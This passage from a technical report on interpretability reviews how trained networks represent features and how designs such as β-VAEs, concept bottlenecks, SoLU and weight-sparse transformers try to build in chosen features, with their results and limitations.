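where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program based on this law needs to know only the masses and the planet's current position and velocity. If the network relied on the same variables, it should use them when it learns a related task from a few examples. Vafa and others therefore gave it many small new tasks and checked whether it treated planets with the same masses, positions and velocities alike. It showed little tendency to do so. When they trained it further to predict forces, the formulas that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and they varied between samples of solar systems.

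This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network had learned nothing systematic about orbits. The simulation left out the small forces between planets, so every planet moved along a fixed ellipse. Kepler described such orbits before Newton, without any concept of gravitational force. A network could estimate the shape of the ellipse from earlier positions and use it to predict later ones. Researchers who look only for force would then make the same mistake as those who looked for black and white in Othello-GPT.

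Kepler's method would fail if the planets strongly attracted one another, and so would a network that relied on it. Vafa and others also tested networks trained on Othello. When these networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the successful probes, since a network can store the whole board but rely mainly on the legal moves, which are all its training rewarded.

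### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and others, compares networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs that point's colour or brightness, so running it on every point draws an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and the site randomly varied the networks that drew them. After many rounds of selection, one network drew a skull. Kumar and others then used ordinary gradient-based training to make another network draw the same skull.

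The two pictures looked nearly identical, but changing a single weight affected them differently. In the evolved network, changing one weight could open and close the skull's mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts of the skull.

Kumar and others call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent affect each other. For example, a network could draw both eyes of a symmetrical face at once by drawing an eye wherever the distance from the centre line, |x|, is 0.4. Or it could draw each eye separately, at x = −0.4 and x = 0.4. Both methods give the same picture, but enlarging the eyes in the second means changing two mechanisms.

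The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce such structures. If so, making a network more accurate won't necessarily make its features more like the intended ones. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops this idea in theory and points out that two networks can match on all the observed data but differ after an intervention.

The two skull networks differ in more than their training method. Picbreeder's users chose among variations over many rounds, which may have favoured networks whose weights changed the picture in pleasing ways. The trained network had to reproduce only one fixed picture. Its training included no skull with an open mouth, so nothing encouraged it to develop a separate control for the mouth. A fairer test would be to train a network on many skulls with different mouths and eyes, then check whether changing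 single weights still distorts the whole face.

Modular addition is also a counterexample to any claim that gradient-based training always fractures what it learns. Training replaced thousands of memorised answers with a few circles that the network uses for every pair of numbers. But the network had to answer pairs it hadn't seen, and weight decay penalised storing separate answers. It isn't clear how closely the training of large models resembles these conditions.

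### From small networks to large ones

Results can change with size even among small networks. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. McCracken and colleagues found that simple one-layer networks use every possible circle, while networks with more layers use far fewer. In the smallest Othello network, researchers could read the board from the network's internal state, but the network did not use it. A large model may therefore not contain the same features as a one-layer network trained on the same task.

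In the first modular addition study, Nanda, Chan and their colleagues were cautious about extending their results to large models. Their network had one task and one main mechanism, and understanding it still took a lot of manual work. A large model has many mechanisms, which may share neurons, and nobody can test it on every input or write down a complete solution to compare it with.

Chess gives some reason for optimism, because it has known variables but is far too complex for a network to memorise. A chess programmer would expect a strong program to consider future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that its network represents the best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations.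 This shows that a network built for performance can contain an intended variable, but not that it searches through possible games as a conventional chess program would.

Studying a small network can correctly predict which features a larger model contains but not how the model uses them. Llama-3.1-8B has circles like those from modular addition, including one for the months, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers questions about months with ordinary addition instead of rotation. A small network trained only on months would not need ordinary addition, whereas Llama needs it for many other tasks and can reuse it here.

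## Networks trained to have chosen features

The networks described so far developed their features as a by-product of learning a task, and researchers looked for the features afterwards. Designers can also try to build features in by adding a term to the training objective, labelling what the inner layers should represent, or restricting the connections. This usually makes the network somewhat less accurate. The network can also meet the added requirement without learning the intended feature, and this failure is easy to miss.

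### One number for each factor

Suppose a program draws pictures of simple shapes, varying factors such as position, size and angle independently. A designer might hope that a network trained only on the pictures would represent each factor with its own number. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

The best-known method for this is the β-VAE, a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE). It works in three steps:

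1. An encoder turns the image x into a short list of numbers, z. For each entry it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, then draws the value at random from the bell curve they describe.
2. A decoder rebuilds the image from these values.
3. Training improves the reconstruction, but penalises each bell curve for differing from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1.

The quantity to maximise, averaged over all images, is

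E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is high if the decoder assigns the original image a high probability. The second is the penalty, where q stands for the encoder's bell curves and p for the standard ones. For one entry, the penalty before multiplying by β is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An entry that carries no information about the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is 0. An entry that encodes a precise value, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of 3.8, or 15.2 if β is 4. A high β therefore increases the penalty for encoding information, and the designers hoped this would make the network encode one important factor at a time.

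In an encouraging early test, reported in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a network with ten entries and β = 4 learned to use five of them to represent the factors behind a set of simple images, while the other five carried no information. With β = 0, the network mixed the factors together. But the method reconstructs images less accurately than an ordinary VAE, a limitation listed in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018).

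### Why pictures alone aren't enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can work for every kind of data. Take any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. There are infinitely many reversible ways to mix them into a new list in which every entry depends on every factor, but which has exactly the same statistical distribution as the original. The proof constructs such a mixture:

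1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which spreads its values evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each percentile into a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result so that every new entry is a mixture of all the old ones. Independent standard bell curves form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to restore the original distribution of each entry.

A drawing program might have two independent settings, position a and size b, that each follow a standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71a + 0.71b and 0.71a − 0.71b. A second program could take these two mixtures as its settings and recover a and b from them before drawing. It would draw the same pictures as the first, each equally often. A method that has access only to the pictures can't distinguish the two programs, so if its two numbers match one program's settings, they are mixtures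 of the other's.

This is a harder version of the rotated code problem from the start of the report, because researchers can no longer identify the right axes from the data. Sparse coding avoids the problem by assuming that each feature is usually absent and that features combine by addition. Locatello and colleagues argue that disentanglement depends on assumptions about both the network and the data, and that researchers should state them. They don't claim that disentanglement is impossible in practice.

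Researchers trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random seed, which often made enough difference for a network with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

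Calculating a disentanglement score requires the true factors, so researchers who don't know them can't use the score to pick the best of many trained networks. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise a good run without the true factors. Settings chosen on one set of images did little better on another set than settings chosen at random.

One of their results shows that a network can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Most of the methods discourage correlations between the randomly drawn values, and stronger penalties did reduce those correlations. But researchers use the means as the finished representation, and correlations between the means generally increased, except with a method that penalised them directly.

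The study used simple images and one basic network design, so other designs might do better. It is also unclear what "better" means, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the scores don't always agree on what counts as disentangled. Locatello and colleagues suggest giving the network extra information, such as a few labels, groups of related images or the order of frames in a video.

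### Concept bottlenecks

A more direct solution is to label the features themselves. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify 200 species of bird. One layer had a neuron for each named concept, with ten concepts for the x-rays, such as bone spurs, and 112 for the birds, such as a particular wing colour. The layers below, g, predicted the concepts from the image x, and the layers above, f, predicted the answer from the concepts alone, so the answer was f(g(x)).

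The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then teaches f to use g's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (0–3) | Birds misidentified |
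|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. At least by the obvious measure, accuracy, the concept neurons represented the concepts they were meant to. They got about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 9 per cent for linear probes on an ordinary network. When the researchers corrected just two concepts in each x-ray, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they pasted each bird species onto a new kind of background, the networks with bottlenecks misidentified 48 to 50 per cent of the birds, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary network.

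### What else a concept neuron can carry

A neuron can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information, because its output is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose bone spurs occur in all knees of grade 2 or 3 and in no others, and the bone spur neuron outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for grades 0 to 3. Rounding these values gives the right answer about bone spurs every time. But the layers above receive the unrounded values, so they can use them to determine the exact grade. Researchers call this leakage.

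Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether a concept neuron carries information beyond its concept. They gave an x-ray network a single concept neuron and repeated the experiment for each of the ten concepts. Someone who knew only the concept's true value could predict the grade with a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80. Jointly trained networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the neuron must have carried extra information about the grade. Networks trained independently or sequentially had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, about the same as predicting from the concept alone.

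This test doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the neuron. Koh and colleagues had noticed that when they gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted x-ray grades slightly less accurate. A hidden grade may help explain this. If f depends on it, correcting the concept removes the information f was using.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate the influence of each pixel, to see which parts of the image affected the concept neurons. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. The maps are weaker evidence than the single-neuron test, and the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for this purpose.

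The labels could be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues gave all the birds of a species in the training data the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a crow whose wings are hidden would still be labelled "black wings". A network that recognises the crow by its beak can predict this label correctly even though the image doesn't show the wings.

Each fix has a drawback. Margeloiu and colleagues recommend independent training, because f then learns from the true concepts and cannot learn a hidden code. In the bird experiment, this raised the error from 19.9 to 24.0 per cent. Koh and colleagues also tried converting each concept score to a probability before passing it to f. Corrections then worked better, but the error rose to 22.4 per cent, and the decimals of a probability can still carry extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that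 the original training objective never limited what information a concept's part of the network could carry, and proposes penalizing information unrelated to the concept.

None of these repairs helps if the list of concepts is incomplete. Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts to assign the grade, and the concepts' true values predict it with an error of only 0.16. For most tasks, nobody has a list this good. Koh and colleagues considered adding a second path around the bottleneck for whatever the list omits. But that path could also carry information about the listed concepts, so correcting a concept neuron would no longer change everything the network computes about that concept.

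### Mixed features without superposition

Concept labels are expensive, so some designers restrict how a classifier may use its features and let training determine what those features are. One such classifier, the QPM, typically describes each class by at most five features from a shared list. Each feature counts either fully towards a class or not at all. The idea is that a feature shared by several classes has to detect something they have in common.

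Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) say in *MonoQPM* that this design rules out superposition among the final features, but that the features still respond to seemingly unrelated things. To study this, they trained the classifier on a mixture of birds and cars and found features that it used for both. They then split each feature into several, according to which neurons inside the network were active along with it. This separated the birds from the cars perfectly, although the method had no labels for the two groups.

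The split also helped with ordinary photographs. A classifier can return a list of possible classes long enough to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. For a guarantee of 88 per cent on ImageNet, the classifier needed lists only 66 per cent as long with the split features as with the original ones, so the mixing had been hurting its performance.

It is less certain that the features had several meanings. Norrenbrock and colleagues assume that birds and cars are very unlikely to share a concept, but people assumed the same about cats and cars until Cammarata noticed the V shape they share. A feature for a pointed outline could respond to both a gull and a sports car, and the network could still easily tell them apart using other neurons.

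### Experts without subjects

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router chooses which groups of neurons, or experts, to use for each token. Designers use it mainly to save computation, but the name "expert" suggests that one group might handle biology and another law. If so, researchers could learn something about what the model was doing from the router's choices.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on an open model from the French company Mistral AI, examined whether the model's experts specialize by subject. In each layer, a router picks two of eight experts to process each token. It chose the experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Its choices depended more on the form of the text. For example, it often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and it did likewise with indentation.

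*OLMoE* (2024) reported much more specialisation in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer. The router used some of them mainly for particular kinds of text, such as arXiv papers or code, so the Mixtral result doesn't apply to every mixture of experts. But even if an expert were devoted to biology, knowing that wouldn't show what any of its many neurons does.

### Competition between neurons

Another approach is to make it costly for a network to spread a feature over many neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and others, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced the usual activation function with one called SoLU. If u is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, each neuron outputs

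u_i × e^(u_i) / Σ e^(u_j)

The fraction is the neuron's share of a total in which large inputs count far more than small ones. A neuron with a large input therefore suppresses the rest. When a pattern is spread over several neurons with small inputs, those neurons mostly suppress one another.

This increased the number of neurons that people could interpret. But Barez and colleagues describe how features could survive in the weak activations. A later step, layer normalisation, rescales the whole list to a standard size and can make the weak activations strong again. An example with four neurons shows how:

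| Pattern | Inputs | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two weak neurons | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

SoLU makes the strong neuron about ten times as active as either weak one. Normalisation reduces that ratio to less than two, so the next layer can use the spread-out pattern quite easily. Someone who looked only at strong activations would therefore think the network was cleaner than it is. Bricken and colleagues later showed that training can favour neurons with two meanings even without such a loophole.

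### Removing most of the weights

A designer can restrict the whole network if a single restriction leaves a way around it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and others, 2025), from OpenAI, does this by limiting the number of connections. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each table to zero, and it gradually reduces the number it keeps. The sparsest models keep fewer than 1 per cent of their weights, so each neuron takes input from only a few others.

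The remaining circuits can be small enough to read in full. In one task, the model has to close quoted text in a Python program with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text. On average, circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Barez and colleagues report ablation evidence that the circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the task.

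Of these methods, training sparse models has probably come closest to producing the parts an engineer would have designed. But sparser models predict text less well and take substantially more computing power to train. Larger models have smaller circuits at the same performance, but so far it has been difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also chose simple tasks, so we can't infer much from them about how the same models handle, for example, a sarcastic remark.

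A less demanding option is to restrict only attention. Barez and colleagues do this by further training an existing language model until each attention head draws on only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. This makes it easier to see where information comes from, but not what it means.

### Neurons that say yes or no

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changed what each unit can compute. Each unit in his model contains two detectors, A and B, with outputs between 0 and 1. It combines them as A × B, which means "A and B", or as A × (1 − B), which means "A but not B". For example, if A detects capital letters and B detects the start of a sentence, the second combination picks out capitalised words that don't start a sentence, many of which are names.

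These readings make sense only if the detectors' outputs are close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore penalised v(1 − v), where v is a detector's output. The penalty is zero at both ends and highest at 0.5. At first this ruined the model, and only 2 per cent of the detectors in the feed-forward layers, which hold the neurons, turned out useful. The reason is a simple identity:

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

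Here μ is the detector's average output. A detector that outputs 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0. A dead detector, which always outputs 0, also has a penalty of 0. The penalty therefore did nothing to prevent dead detectors, and training produced mostly those. Oskin solved this by adding a second penalty for detectors whose output varies too little. He also let each unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary activation function.

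In the final model, 78 per cent of the feed-forward detectors were "selective", meaning that their outputs varied and were mostly near 0 or 1. Oskin reports that the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one. It was also easier to edit, because changing one unit affected unrelated text much less.

The 78 per cent figure calls for caution because it measures nearly the same properties that the penalties rewarded. Oskin notes that many detectors vary only slightly more than the threshold requires, so the figure can swing by tens of percentage points during training. Most importantly, a detector can give a clear yes or no to a set of tokens that have nothing obvious in common. When Oskin checked which words the feed-forward units promoted, only 38.7 per cent matched a category he could name. He trained each version of the model once, so nobody knows whether a second run would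 produce the same detectors.

### Separate channels

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) restricted what each part of the model can change, without altering the neurons themselves. They split the running list of numbers for each token into two, one that only attention can change and one that only the feed-forward layers can change. They also limited how much the attention heads could mix their information.

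In models with fewer than 30 million weights, trained on school materials, a moderate limit on mixing raised the loss by 2.5 per cent and complete separation raised it by 7.9 per cent. However, both increases were measured against a model that already had two lists. In another experiment, splitting the list raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5 per cent, so the full design raises the loss by more than the headline 2.5 per cent.

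Removing the attention list raised the loss by 36 per cent, and removing the other list raised it by 9.5 per cent. Kerce and Fox take this to confirm that the lists have different functions. The result shows that the model uses both lists, but the attention list also starts out with the identity of each token, so removing it was bound to do more harm. With this design, researchers can tell which component wrote a number, but they still have to work out what the number means, as in any other transformer.

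### Chosen features and chosen forms

Only concept bottlenecks, of these designs, let designers choose the features themselves. With the others, designers choose a form, such as independent numbers, few connections or outputs near 0 and 1, and hope that recognisable features will take that form.

| Design | What the designers specified | What training produced | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and similar methods | Independent entries with little information | The intended factors in some runs | Ten-entry codes for simple images |
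| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Named concepts | The concepts, plus hidden information about the answer | Standard image classifiers |
| Concept bottleneck, independent training | Named concepts | The concepts, possibly inferred from the wrong parts of the image | Standard image classifiers |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Few connections | Small readable circuits for simple tasks | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
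| Oskin's transformer | Outputs near 0 or 1 | Decisive detectors, with fewer than half of the units nameable | 125 million weights |
| Dual-stream transformer | Separate lists for attention and feed-forward layers | Separate lists, with no test of what their entries mean | Under 30 million weights |

Joint training is the clearest case of a neuron being labeled as a feature without working as the designers intended. The bone spur neuron correctly predicts bone spurs, but the rest of the network can use its output for something else. Independent training comes closer to the designers' intention because the rest of the network never learns from the neuron's unrounded output, so it can't come to rely on extra information encoded there. Weight sparsity seems to work for a similar reason, since a network with few connections has fewer ways to encode extra information. SoLU networks could still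 encode it in their weak activations.

The language models in the table are also small. Even Oskin's has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019.
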